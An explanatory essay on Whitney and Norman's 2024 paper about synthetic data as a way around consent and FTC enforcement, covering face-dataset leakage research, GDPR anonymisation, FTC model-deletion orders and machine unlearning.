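# Cedric Deslandes Whitney on synthetic data as a way around consent and data-protection law

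## Whitney's 2024 paper, kinds of synthetic data and the role of consent

Synthetic data is data that developers make to stand in for real-world data, with no one-to-one match to a real person or event. A synthetic face, for example, can look as convincing as a photograph without showing any particular person. Developers train and test machine-learning models on synthetic data when real data is scarce, expensive or too sensitive to share, and it is especially attractive in healthcare and finance.

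Privacy law in the United States relies heavily on consent, and synthetic data makes consent harder to rely on. A company that trains a face-recognition model on synthetic faces seems to need nobody's permission, even if it made those faces from photographs of real people who never agreed. Cedric Deslandes Whitney, an AI governance researcher, and Justin Norman, then a colleague at the University of California, Berkeley, call this consent circumvention, which means using synthetic data in a way that avoids or hides the need for people's consent. Their 2024 argument depends on how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, uses missing consent to act against unlawfully trained models.

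### Whitney and the paper

Whitney came to the subject from industry, after working on machine-learning operations and data partnerships at Owkin, a healthcare AI start-up, and interned at the FTC and with IBM's AI research team during graduate school. IAPP's *Cedric Whitney*, a speaker profile from a privacy professionals' association, describes doctoral research at Berkeley's School of Information on when and how developers delete and retrain AI systems. The research covered model deletion (orders to destroy models built with unlawfully obtained data), machine unlearning (methods for removing or suppressing the influence of chosen data in a trained model) and synthetic data. MINT's *Cedric Whitney*, a later profile from a research group Whitney is affiliated with, presents the dissertation as a study of when synthetic data and unlearning improve privacy and when they add new risks. Hutson,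 Whitney and Conrad continued the work on unlearning in *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law-review article whose author note lists Whitney as holding the PhD.

*Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) sets out two risks of synthetic data, a false appearance of diversity and the circumvention of consent. Whitney and Norman presented the paper at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It received one of at least five Best Paper Awards that year (ACM FAccT, *List of accepted papers*).

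Whitney and Norman trace their paper to the realisation, during an earlier project of Norman's, that the risks of synthetic data had received little attention. That project, *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023), tested whether systems that score above 95 per cent in ordinary tests stay accurate on the poor images that police often work with. In a simulated police line-up, the system received an image of one person and had to pick that person out of six faces, the other five being the most similar-looking people in the dataset. On real photographs, two widely used systems, FaceNet and ArcFace, chose correctly 73.1 and 82.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 16.7. The team also wanted to vary pose, masks, glasses and lighting one at a time, which scraped photographs do not allow, so they rendered 200,000 images of 8,000 invented people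 with commercial software from Synthesis AI.

The two halves of their paper rest on different kinds of evidence. The half on diversity is an insider's case study, since Norman had built the datasets for the earlier evaluation. The half on consent analyzes FTC enforcement, guided by one author's time at the agency but drawing only on public knowledge. Whitney and Norman start from cases about real people's data and reason about how synthetic data would affect such cases. They do not describe a company that has escaped FTC enforcement by using synthetic data, and in their closing statement they hope that nobody will read the paper as a playbook.

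Whitney and Norman call the first risk diversity-washing, which means using synthetic data to respond only superficially to a fair complaint about who is missing from a dataset. An early test of the Synthesis AI software showed how easily this can happen. With race set to random, the software produced faces that were evenly split by gender and looked varied at first glance, but white men and women predominated, and the software lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. Whitney and Norman give no counts for that test, but the 2023 evaluation does break down its synthetic data by race. That data was imbalanced in a different way, with 1,659 white people, 208 Black people and 5,633 people in a single category for everyone else. In both cases, a user who checked only the balance of men and women would have missed the problem. Toh and Park (2025), in *Fake It Till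 You Make It*, also question the claim that synthetic data is a risk-free solution to algorithmic bias.

### Generated, augmented and procedural data

Synthetic data can be made in several ways, some more closely tied to real people than others. Whitney and Norman distinguish these methods by how much each derives from a real dataset.

Augmented data is the kind of synthetic data closest to real data, because it consists of altered copies of real records. A blurred photograph of an actor, for example, is synthetic data in this sense but still shows that actor. For the line-up tests, Norman and colleagues took photographs from CASIA-WebFace, a research collection of nearly half a million images of 10,575 people, and blurred them, added noise or lowered their resolution. The collection's makers had gathered the pictures, mostly of celebrities, from public sources without asking for informed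 consent.

Generated data is the output of a generative model, which learns the patterns in its training examples and produces new examples in the same style. A developer might train one on the photographs in CASIA-WebFace and use it to produce faces that are not in the collection. Those photographs are the seed data, the data from real people used to make the synthetic data. Researchers can measure how far removed the synthetic data is from those people, though they have had trouble doing it well.

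Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, compared every image in six generated face datasets with every image in the relevant generator's training set. They scored the similarity of each pair with a face-recognition model, then inspected the 1,500 highest-scoring pairs for each dataset. All six datasets contained faces very close to real training photographs. Some were nearly the same picture, and others showed apparently the same person in a new pose or light. Taken alone, the scores would have meant that almost every synthetic image matched a real person. The researchers distrusted that result because the high-scoring pairs included children, whom the software easily confuses, and images with no face. They reported only examples on which several observers all agreed.

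Their caution was justified. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, showed that tests relying on a similarity threshold also find "leaks" from collections the generator never saw, in some cases for 100 per cent of the synthetic images. With enough real faces to search through, a close match to somebody nearly always turns up. Their replacement measure allows for this. It takes each synthetic face's similarity to its nearest real face and compares it with how similar real people are to their own nearest lookalikes:

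$$SO = 100\int_{-1}^{1} f_S(x)\,F_R(x)\,dx$$

Here $f_S$ is the distribution of the synthetic faces' similarity scores, and $F_R(x)$ is the share of real faces whose nearest lookalike scores no higher than $x$. A result of 50 means that synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real people are to one another, and a higher result suggests leakage. Three of nine datasets leaked (CemiFace, SFace2 and IDNet). Most synthetic images drew on several identities.

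The two studies can both be right, because a dataset can contain a few near-copies that a person can spot even if the dataset as a whole is not unusually close to its training data. Some generated faces reproduce a real individual, but a more typical one is a blend of many people, and no single person could identify it as their own face.

Procedural data is the furthest removed from real people. Designers build it from components and rules, much as a player builds a video game character by starting from a base face and choosing the features. The base often comes from scans of real heads. Whitney and Norman describe the resulting faces as low-fidelity representations, very far removed from the people who were scanned. There may be few such people. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset contains 100,000 invented individuals derived from 511 scans, only 30 of which are of Black men. Outside face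 recognition there may be no human source at all, as in a simulation of money laundering by software agents.

Norman's view of procedural faces seems to have shifted. In 2023 Norman and colleagues wrote that a graphics pipeline does not raise the privacy concerns of a generative approach that relies on images of real people. A year later Whitney and Norman called procedural data derivative too, because tools like Synthesis AI's often start from face and body scans, and they judged the consent behind such scans ambiguous at best. The later view looks sounder for that software, which was never purely procedural because it combines classic rendering with generative synthesis. Newer datasets mix the methods more thoroughly. For example, the identities in Digi2Real, a dataset listed by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, go back to 511 head scans, but its generator was trained on about 42 million real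 images.

### Utility, fidelity and privacy

Whitney and Norman use a framework from Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) to explain the problem with simply making synthetic faces that resemble nobody. The framework comes from *Synthetic Data*, an explainer that the Royal Society commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, and it judges synthetic data on three attributes. Utility is how useful the data is for a given task, which researchers often check by training a model on synthetic data and testing it on real data. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic dataset matches the real one statistically. Privacy depends on how much the synthetic data reveals about the real data behind it.

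As a rule of thumb, Jordon and colleagues write, privacy falls as fidelity rises. Their example is a dataset about wealth that includes a multi-billionaire. A generator either gets the statistics on the very rich wrong or exposes that person. They also stress that synthetic data is not automatically private, and that comparing a finished dataset with the original isn't enough to establish its privacy rigorously. The strongest guarantees, such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the output, apply to the process that generates the data. However, no efficient method can guarantee differential privacy and also preserve the correlations between every pair of features for every possible dataset.

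The conflict is unusually sharp for faces. An analyst can often blur the individuals in a table of incomes and keep the averages, but a face-recognition model has to learn the details that tell one person from another. As Whitney and Norman point out, a face obscured until nobody could identify it is therefore less useful as training data. It is also hard to make synthetic faces a faithful substitute for real ones. In the 2023 line-ups, FaceNet performed about as well on synthetic faces as on real ones (75.5 against 73.1 per cent), but ArcFace scored 95.6 per cent on the synthetic set and 82.7 on the real one. Testing ArcFace on the synthetic faces alone would have made it seem much more reliable than it was. The team had to adjust how heavily they degraded the synthetic images before the two sets of results agreed.

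### Notice, consent and the FTC

A developer who uses real faces instead of synthetic ones must deal with consent law. Under the American approach, usually called notice and consent, a company tells people what data it will collect and why, typically in a privacy policy, and they either agree or stay away. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this "privacy self-management". Its test is whether people consented, regardless of whether the practice was a good one. Some statutes explicitly require consent. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, for instance, gave plaintiffs grounds to sue IBM for putting their publicly available photographs into a face dataset without written consent.

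This kind of consent belongs to the data subject, a person whose data is in a dataset. Whitney and Norman distinguish the data subject from the model subject, a person affected by a model's decisions, whether or not their data trained it. Both terms come from the researchers Mehtab Khan and Alex Hanna. Someone whose holiday photo ends up in a training set is a data subject. A shopper whom a store's cameras mistake for a thief is a model subject, and has usually had no say in how the system was built.

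The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and the FTC has filled much of the gap with Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. The FTC can act against a practice on either ground.

A practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The FTC does not have to prove intent. It has brought deception claims against companies that broke their own privacy policies, failed to keep promises about data security or gave too little notice of what they collected. Jevan Hutson, Whitney's co-author on the 2026 article, said in an interview with the University of Washington School of Law that in a typical case, a company states one purpose in its privacy policy and then uses the data for another, or collects more than it disclosed.

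A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC used its power over unfair practices against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose biased face-recognition system falsely flagged people in certain protected groups as likely criminals. Whitney and Norman call the case the first of its kind and its facts particularly bad, because the company had skipped even basic risk assessment and violated an earlier settlement.

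Neither legal test mentions consent, but consent matters much more under deception than under unfairness. People can agree only to what a company has told them, so a company that goes beyond its notice both misleads them and acts without their consent. The FTC can therefore step in when a company collects the data, before any model has hurt anyone, and in settlements it has required companies to delete the models as well as the data. Under unfairness, consent matters only indirectly, in deciding whether people could have avoided the injury. The agency must also show that the injury is substantial, or likely to be, and weigh it against the benefits. In the cases Whitney and Norman reviewed, the FTC had used its unfairness power only after a model was in use.

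## How synthetic data could get around consent

A company that never seems to need anyone's consent gives the FTC little reason to ask how it gathered its data. Whitney and Norman build their argument about consent circumvention on that observation. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. The FTC's cases against models have depended on showing that a company collected and used data deceptively, often because it lacked proper consent.
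2. Synthetic data still derives from real people.
3. Making synthetic data hides those people, or cuts the link to them altogether.
4. The FTC therefore loses much of its power to step in when a company collects data, and has to wait until the company puts a model to use.

Whitney and Norman claim both that synthetic data derives from real people and that the link to those people disappears. These claims are in tension, and Whitney and Norman can hold both only because they have different kinds of synthetic data in mind. "Circumvent" means something different for each kind. If a developer used people's data without permission, the original wrong remains, and the FTC's difficulty is finding it. But nobody's consent was missing if no real person's data was used.

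### Three ways to circumvent consent

Synthetic data might let a developer avoid the legal need for consent, hide a breach of the law, or leave a breach that an investigator suspects but cannot prove. Only the first exposes a gap in the law itself, while the other two are failures of enforcement that better records could reduce.

For augmented data, the argument shows only that violations could be harder to prove. A blurred photograph of an actor needs the same permission as a sharp one, but a training set may mix originals with copies that are degraded to different levels and drawn from different subsets of people. Whitney and Norman point out that FTC enforcers already find it hard to establish whether a company set aside one version of a dataset for testing.

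Synthetic data makes it easier to conceal the use of people's data without their consent. A synthetic face may not show whose photographs were used to train the generator, and unless the developer kept a record of data lineage (where the data came from and what was made from it), an investigator may be unable to find out. Whitney and Norman describe consent as a right that people mostly exercise after the fact, by discovering a violation and prompting a regulator to act. People who can't recognise themselves in a synthetic face won't discover the violation.

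Procedural data comes closest to getting around consent. Whitney and Norman write that with this kind of data, consent is "no longer a procedural hook to limit downstream harms". That is hard to reconcile with their view that procedural data is derivative too, unless the two statements apply to different datasets. A simulation of money laundering may contain nobody's data, so consent would not apply, whereas a face built on a head scan still depends on the person scanned.

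### CASIA-WebFace and the IBM lawsuit

CASIA-WebFace, the celebrity collection that Norman's team degraded for its line-ups, is the clearest case of missing consent. The people in it also face a particular risk because, as Whitney and Norman note, a face-recognition model becomes more accurate on the individuals in its training data. One company could train a generator on the collection and sell the resulting faces to another, which could then train a recognition model on them. The buyer would never have held a photograph of a celebrity, and the collection's strict rules against commercial use may no longer apply to it.

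Yet for scraped faces, the deception claim that synthetic data removes was already weak. A deception claim requires that the company was likely to mislead consumers, and a company that scrapes pictures from public websites may never have told the people in them anything. The FTC's usual theory works best against a company that breaks a promise to its own users.

Whitney and Norman cite *Vance v. IBM*, the Illinois biometric-privacy suit over IBM's "Diversity in Faces" dataset, but wrongly write that the court "affirmed that IBM violated" the statute. In 2020 the judge ruled on IBM's motion to dismiss and let the case go ahead. At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling still helps Whitney and Norman's argument, because it suggests that a company cannot end such a suit simply by pointing out that the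 photographs were public.

Synthetic data would make a suit like *Vance* harder to bring. Plaintiffs have to connect the defendant to their own faces, and few could do so if the company held only generated faces. They might still have a claim against whoever trained the generator, if they found out that their faces had been used.

### Whose consent does a FaceSynthetics face need?

Microsoft's FaceSynthetics is a different case because it has about 196 invented faces for each of its 511 head scans. If the designers made each face from a single scan, adding new hair and clothing, one person's refusal would affect about 200 faces. If they instead fitted a statistical model to all the scans and drew new face shapes from it, every face would depend a little on all 511 people, so one refusal would affect the entire dataset.

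Consent still matters in both versions. A company can ask 511 people for consent when they come in for a scan, which it could not do with the celebrities in CASIA-WebFace. What those people agreed to matters more than whether they signed a form. Whitney and Norman observe that consent violations often arise when a company collects data for one purpose and reuses it for another. Someone who agreed to a scan for computer graphics has not obviously agreed to help train police software. Whitney and Norman do not report what Microsoft's participants signed. They judge consent to be ambiguous at best for commercial tools like Synthesis AI's, and it would be unfair to apply that judgement to Microsoft without evidence.

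Because so few Black men were scanned, each one also has far more influence on how the dataset represents his group than a participant from a better-represented group has on theirs. Using synthetic data to fill a demographic gap can therefore mean relying most heavily on the few people in that group whose data was collected.

### Rite Aid with synthetic faces

Whitney and Norman use the Rite Aid case to show what regulators could lose. In their account, the pharmacy chain trained its face-recognition system on in-store camera footage without shoppers' consent, so the FTC could have intervened before the system led to any accusations. They argue that if Rite Aid had trained on synthetic faces, only an unfairness claim would have remained. They doubt the FTC could count on winning such claims, because the facts were unusually bad for Rite Aid and the case ended in a settlement.

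The FTC's complaint of December 2023 gives a different account of the footage. The agency alleged that Rite Aid used images, many of them from store cameras, to build a watchlist of suspected wrongdoers, and that software from outside vendors compared shoppers' faces with the list. It objected to poor-quality watchlist pictures, untested accuracy and badly trained staff, but did not base its case on the faces the vendors had used to train their software.

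That undermines much of the counterfactual. A watchlist is useless unless it shows real people, and a camera in a shop films real shoppers. Rite Aid could have bought software trained entirely on synthetic faces and still faced the same allegations about how it used facial recognition. It might also have faced a deception claim, since the FTC alleged that the company did not tell shoppers about the system. Whitney and Norman concede that the agency could allege deception when a system is deployed, or unfairness when data is collected, although it had not done so in the cases they reviewed.

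The Rite Aid case also weakens the premise that enforcement against models depends on deceptive data collection. Whitney and Norman list Rite Aid among the companies that had to delete models after collecting data deceptively, then cite the case as an example of the FTC's power to act against unfair practices. The complaint supports the unfairness reading for the face-recognition claims, and the settlement still required deletion.

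Everalbum, a photo app also on Whitney and Norman's list, is a better test of their argument. The FTC accused it of misleading users about face recognition, and it had used their photographs to develop the technology. If Everalbum had generated synthetic faces from those photographs and trained only on the output, it would still have needed its users' consent, but the FTC would have had to trace the model back to the photographs through a generator. The example supports Whitney and Norman's argument that synthetic data can make a violation harder to prove and easier to conceal, but not that it can remove the need for consent.

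They add that the Supreme Court has severely weakened the FTC's power to levy fines, evidently meaning *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The Court held in that case that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek injunctions in federal court, does not let it recover money through restitution or disgorgement. The case did not concern fines, which come from other provisions and which the FTC could rarely obtain for a first violation of Section 5 even before the ruling. *AMG* makes non-monetary orders such as model deletion more valuable to the agency. But it limits deception and unfairness cases alike, so it gives no particular reason to worry about the FTC having only unfairness claims left.

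### Training a generator under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers practically any operation on personal data, including training a generator on photographs of identifiable people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applies this rule to scraping in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A company that collects, stores, organises or retrieves personal data to train generative AI has to comply with the GDPR, even if the data was public.

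Consent is only one of the legal grounds for processing personal data. The EDPB notes that private companies that scrape data for AI training often rely on "legitimate interest" instead. Such a company must pursue a legitimate interest, need the personal data to achieve it, and show that people's rights and interests do not take precedence. Processing faces to identify people also requires one of the narrower grounds for biometric data, such as explicit consent.

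Whitney and Norman's premise about missing consent therefore does not fully apply in Europe. A European regulator can challenge a company's training of a generator if the company fails any part of the legitimate-interest test, even if it deceived nobody. A developer that passes the test may lawfully train on data from people who never agreed, without using synthetic data.

The EDPB recommends synthetic data as a way of collecting less personal data. It says scrapers should consider synthetic data before gathering personal data and, where feasible, substitute it for some or all of the real data afterwards. This helps privacy only if whoever made the synthetic data did so lawfully. In *Synthetic data and data protection laws*, D'Acquisto, who advises the Italian data-protection authority on technology, likewise looks separately at generation and use, two phases in which a developer might still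 process personal data.

### When synthetic data counts as personal data

Once the faces exist, the GDPR still applies to them only if they are personal data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a law-firm commentary, explains that data can meet this test in two ways, either because it does not "relate" to an individual at all or because the individual is not identifiable. A face blended from thousands of people could reasonably be called anonymous in either way, but a near-copy of a training photograph could hardly be.

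The same dataset can also be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The European Data Protection Board took this "relative" approach from *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment of the EU Court of Justice about comments that an EU banking agency had stripped of names and passed to a consultancy. A developer that keeps its seed photographs could match them to its synthetic faces. A buyer without access to the photographs might be unable to, so data-protection law could apply to the developer but not the buyer.

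That is the strongest support in European law for Whitney and Norman's argument. An earlier EDPB opinion, 28/2024, goes further. The board considered a company that trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, and concluded that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation and that the original illegality should not affect it. Regulators can still penalise the unlawful training. But if the same reasoning extends to an anonymous synthetic dataset, as seems natural, an initial breach would not necessarily affect everyone who later uses the data.

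In *Are synthetic health data 'personal data'?*, Mitchell and Redrup Hill (2023) examined that question for the UK medicines regulator. According to a summary by the research programme DARE UK, regulators and legal commentators presume that synthetic data generated from real patients is personal unless the developer can show that the risk of identification is remote. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas in the American setting that Whitney and Norman discuss, the FTC has to find the link itself.

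In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected the change in their negotiating position of October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the existing definition still applied. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the member states also want to clarify when a person counts as identifiable, and that they support an exemption, with added safeguards, for using sensitive data to develop AI. The campaign group noyb (2026) called the result a set of massive loopholes for AI. If lawmakers make it easier to train on real data, developers will have less reason to use synthetic data to avoid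 the rules.

### What the output reveals about the seed data

Whether a synthetic dataset is anonymous depends partly on how much of its seed data leaks through. Six of the nine face datasets that Borsukiewicz and colleagues examined passed their lookalike test.

That would not satisfy the GDPR by itself, because the regulation protects each individual and the test scores a whole dataset. The people in even a handful of near-copies would still be identifiable. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) proposes testing for the things an attacker might try. The paper pairs each risk in European anonymisation guidance with a type of attack:

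| Risk to a person | Attack that tests for it |
|---|---|
| Someone can single them out | Differencing: comparing results that differ by one person's record |
| Someone can link records about them | Membership inference: working out whether their record was in the seed data |
| Someone can infer facts about them | Attribute inference: deducing a detail that the attacker did not know |

On this analysis, synthetic data alone does not remove the regulatory risk. Differential privacy can be enough in suitable contexts, but similarity-based privacy metrics are unlikely to meet the legal standard. The analysis supports Whitney and Norman's claim that synthetic data remains derivative, because even a dataset without recognisable copies can reveal who was in the seed data.

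Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2025), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, explain that the risk of leakage grows when synthetic records reproduce rare combinations of traits, which leaves minorities and outliers most exposed. If a developer creates extra profiles for a small group from a handful of real ones, the new profiles may be traceable to the real ones. Strong privacy methods lower this risk, but they tend to reduce accuracy most for the same under-represented groups.

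### Real versus synthetic, or risky versus safe

Cofone and colleagues were replying to *Synthetic Data: Legal Implications of the Data-Generation Revolution*, a longer article by two other legal scholars, Gal and Lynskey (2023). Gal and Lynskey argue that existing laws balance values such as privacy and the usefulness of data, and that synthetic data upsets this balance. They accept that many of the problems already arise with collected data, but argue that synthetic data makes them worse and reform more urgent. They classify synthetic data much as Whitney and Norman do, by how far the method that produces it relies on collected data.

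Gal and Lynskey argue that synthetic data can protect people from identification and help companies hold less personal data, but can also move information beyond the reach of laws that cover only identifiable individuals. This is the strongest form of consent circumvention, because the law no longer applies, and they reach this conclusion without relying on the FTC. An older article, *Privacy and Synthetic Datasets* (2019), found that some statutes block harmless sharing because synthetic data might leak information, while others permit sharing that does leak it.

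Cofone and colleagues agree that people may lose legal protection, and think this is even more likely with simulated data and the output of generative models than with altered copies of real records. But they object to drawing a sharp line between real and synthetic data. They argue that regulators should focus on the risk that a use of data creates, which depends at least as much on the assumptions built into synthetic data as on the records behind it. A simulation of a board game can be perfectly reliable without any collected data, but a set of invented CVs for successful female employees is only as reliable as the designer's guess about their careers.

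Cofone and colleagues also describe harms that individual consent rights cannot prevent. These arise when a company uses a model to draw conclusions about people, whether or not their data trained it. An employer that trains a hiring model on simulated applicants must still give it real applicants' details to use it. A company with synthetic data about its users' sexual orientation can learn patterns that let it guess the orientation of strangers. Cofone and colleagues therefore want standards that minimise privacy risk for both collected and synthetic data. Gal and Lynskey worry that a privacy law broad enough to cover such inferences would make much ordinary public data harder to use.

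This objection applies to Whitney and Norman's argument, and they partly anticipate it. They quote Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum's warning that the information a few people volunteer can reveal the same information about many others. Even if everyone in CASIA-WebFace and all 511 people behind FaceSynthetics had given full, informed consent, a shopper whom a store's system mistook for a thief would be no better off. The data subjects' consent matters to that shopper only because its absence gives a regulator an early reason to act. Losing that reason is serious only to the extent that the regulator cannot use unfairness law against the same system in time.

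## Deleting models when the training data was synthetic

When the FTC shows that a company obtained people's data unlawfully, its strongest remedy is model deletion. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), a note by the law firm Weil, reproduces a statement in which Rebecca Slaughter, then the agency's acting chair, justified the remedy. The FTC routinely makes companies give up money they earned by deceiving customers, and she argued that companies that misuse data should give up the resulting algorithms too. Lawyers therefore also call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement.

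Synthetic data puts an extra step between the unlawfully obtained data and the model. Whether a deletion order still applies to the model depends first on how the FTC words the order.

### What the orders cover

The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 against Cambridge Analytica has the broadest wording. The company, a political consultancy, had obtained data about Facebook users and their friends through an app called GSRApp. The order required it to destroy the data and "any information or work product", including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. The company also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it, and could never again use, sell or benefit from either.

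On a natural reading, this wording already covers synthetic data. A synthetic face is information, and if the generator learned from users' photographs, the face originated partly from those photographs. A recognition model trained on such faces is work product that originated partly from the same photographs. But nobody has tested that reading. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt and did not oppose the FTC's motion, so nobody argued over how far the wording extends.

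The 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the photo app, is narrower. It required the company to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from its users (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, Everalbum also had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and face-recognition data it had created without express consent.

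Synthetic faces do not fit easily into any of these categories. A generator trained on users' photographs is clearly a model developed using them, but its output is neither a model nor an algorithm. A recognition model trained only on that output is harder to classify. The FTC could argue that the company developed it partly using the photographs, because the generator was trained on them. The company could reply that it trained the recognition model only on synthetic faces.

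The FTC has interpreted its own wording broadly before. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, worried that the settlement's definition of a face embedding (the numerical template software extracts from a face) would miss some newer kinds. The FTC replied in a letter, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* (2021), that the definition already included them because it covered data derived "in whole or in part" from an image of a face. The agency might well take a similar view of a model trained on synthetic faces, although a court would not have to agree.

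The table below shows how the two wordings would probably apply to a chain that starts with unlawfully used photographs. The last row, a simulation with no human source, is for comparison.

| Item | Cambridge Analytica wording | Everalbum wording |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained on the photographs | Covered | Covered |
| Synthetic faces from the generator | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Recognition model trained on those faces | Covered | Arguable |
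| Simulated data with no human source | Not covered | Not covered |

If this is right, the difficulty Whitney and Norman describe is mostly tracing and proof. The FTC could close much of the remaining gap in scope by returning to its 2019 wording.

Whitney and Norman name five companies as targets of the FTC's deletion cases: Amazon Ring, Rite Aid, Everalbum, Clearview and Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. Including Clearview looks like a mistake, because there appears to be no public FTC deletion order against it. Regulators elsewhere have pursued Clearview, including Canadian privacy authorities, whose joint investigation Hutson and colleagues cite as an example of unlawful scraping. The list also omits Cambridge Analytica, whose order has the most useful wording for synthetic data.

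### Tracing the data and checking the deletion

Whitney and Norman identify three practical obstacles to model deletion. The FTC depends on a company's internal records to work out what the company collected unlawfully and what it built with the data, and some companies keep poor records. Datasets may also mix real, altered and generated faces, each with a different history. Finally, the agency needs a way to check that a company has deleted what it says it has.

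The phrase "in whole or in part" prevents a company from keeping a model by showing that unlawfully obtained photographs made up only a small share of its training data. But it doesn't help an investigator who cannot tell whether the training data included any such photographs.

The Everalbum case shows how much tracing can be required even without synthetic data. The FTC alleged that the company had, on four occasions, used images from users' photos to develop face recognition. The technology from one of those occasions went into both the app and the services that the company sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

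The FTC relies heavily on sworn statements to verify deletion. Cambridge Analytica generally had ten days to delete the material and thirty to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. Everalbum also had to swear to its deletions, keep records and file a compliance report, which the FTC promised to publish with trade secrets removed. According to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*, the company said it had already deleted the training data and algorithms.

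The threat of a perjury charge may deter a company from lying, but it cannot prevent honest mistakes. A company that no longer knows which synthetic faces came from which generator could sincerely swear that it had deleted everything when it had not. The Cambridge Analytica order's requirement to name recipients has the same weakness, because a company can name only the recipients it has kept track of.

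### Unlearning as an alternative to deletion

Deleting a whole model is a drastic response if only a little of its training data was unlawful. Hutson and colleagues examine whether regulators could sometimes order machine unlearning instead. They divide unlearning methods into three families.

Structural removal rebuilds the part of a model that was trained on the unwanted data. The best-known method, SISA, splits the training data into shards, trains a sub-model on each and combines their predictions. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the sub-model that was trained on it. A related method, ARCANE, divides the data by class instead. In image experiments, it cut the time needed for a deletion from nearly 45 minutes to about three, and accuracy on the other classes fell by less than a percentage point. These methods give the strongest assurance that the data is gone, but they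 require a lot of computing power. In SISA's largest image experiment, retraining one shard took eight high-end graphics processors.

Approximate retraining adjusts the finished model. One method changes the model's weights to increase its error on the unwanted record, then trains it briefly on the records that should stay. Others add noise to the most sensitive weights or fine-tune the model on replacement text. In one experiment, researchers used replacement text to make a seven-billion-parameter model "forget" the Harry Potter books in about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for its original training. Such methods can leave traces. An attacker who compares the model before and after unlearning can sometimes identify a deleted record more confidently than from the original model alone.

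Output suppression leaves the learned information in the model but is meant to keep it out of the outputs. A developer might add a filter, write an instruction into the system prompt or train the model to refuse certain requests. Hutson and colleagues say that orders should treat these measures as output controls that do not fulfil a duty to delete, because someone with access to the weights could still extract the data.

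They present unlearning as a complement to model deletion, and the choice of remedy depends on how serious the violation and the harm are. Their enforcement framework starts with the investigation. A regulator could demand an audit of the training data, stop further training on suspect data and ask whether the company can remove one person's data from its model. It could also test whether the model produces personal data.

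A settlement would require the company to remove the unlawful data if feasible, and to delete the model if not. Missing a deadline would trigger partial or full deletion. The regulator could be stricter with deliberate misuse than with negligence, and could require a report each time the company ran an unlearning procedure. This would give developers a good reason to build models that support unlearning before a regulator gets involved.

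The framework's weak point is verification, and Hutson and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed test for it exists. They like SISA partly because repeating a deletion produces the same weights, so an auditor can check the work. But they note that this predictability could let an attacker who has the model from before and after the deletion work out whose record was deleted. They concede that unlearning may still be more theoretical than practical for the largest models.

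Hutson and colleagues consider distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, often on the larger model's outputs. Deleting the larger model leaves the smaller one intact, so they want companies to list every model derived from the original and then patch or retrain each one. They do not discuss synthetic data, but outputs used for distillation are a form of generated data, so the same reasoning should extend to a recognition model trained on synthetic faces. This is an inference from the two papers, neither of which makes the connection.

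### An example with ten shards

A hypothetical example, which comes from neither paper, shows how synthetic data can undo the advantage of sharding. Suppose a developer divides a collection of real photographs into ten shards and trains a sub-model on each. One person, who appears in a single photograph, asks the developer to remove it. The developer retrains one sub-model, which takes about a tenth of the computation needed to retrain all ten.

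Now suppose the developer had first trained a generator on the whole collection and filled the ten shards with its output. The photograph influenced the generator, which made every synthetic face, so the photograph may have influenced all ten shards. To get a system that behaves as if it had been trained without the photograph, the developer may have to retrain the generator, make new faces and retrain all ten sub-models. If the generator takes $g$ units of compute to train and each sub-model takes $c$, removing the photograph would then take $g + 10c$ units instead of $c$.

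Sharding has limits with real data too. If $k$ people each have one photograph in a randomly chosen shard, the expected number of sub-models to retrain is

$$10\,(1 - 0.9^k)$$

That comes to 1 for a single request, about 6.5 for ten requests and more than 9.9 for fifty. Sharding therefore works well for occasional requests, but it would hardly have helped Everalbum, which used photographs from many users. With synthetic data, even the first request can require a complete rebuild.

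The developer could avoid this by training ten smaller generators, each on one shard of real photographs, and keeping their outputs separate. Removing a photograph would then affect only one generator and one sub-model. But each generator would learn from only a tenth of the photographs, which would probably make its faces less varied and might make it more likely to copy its training photographs.

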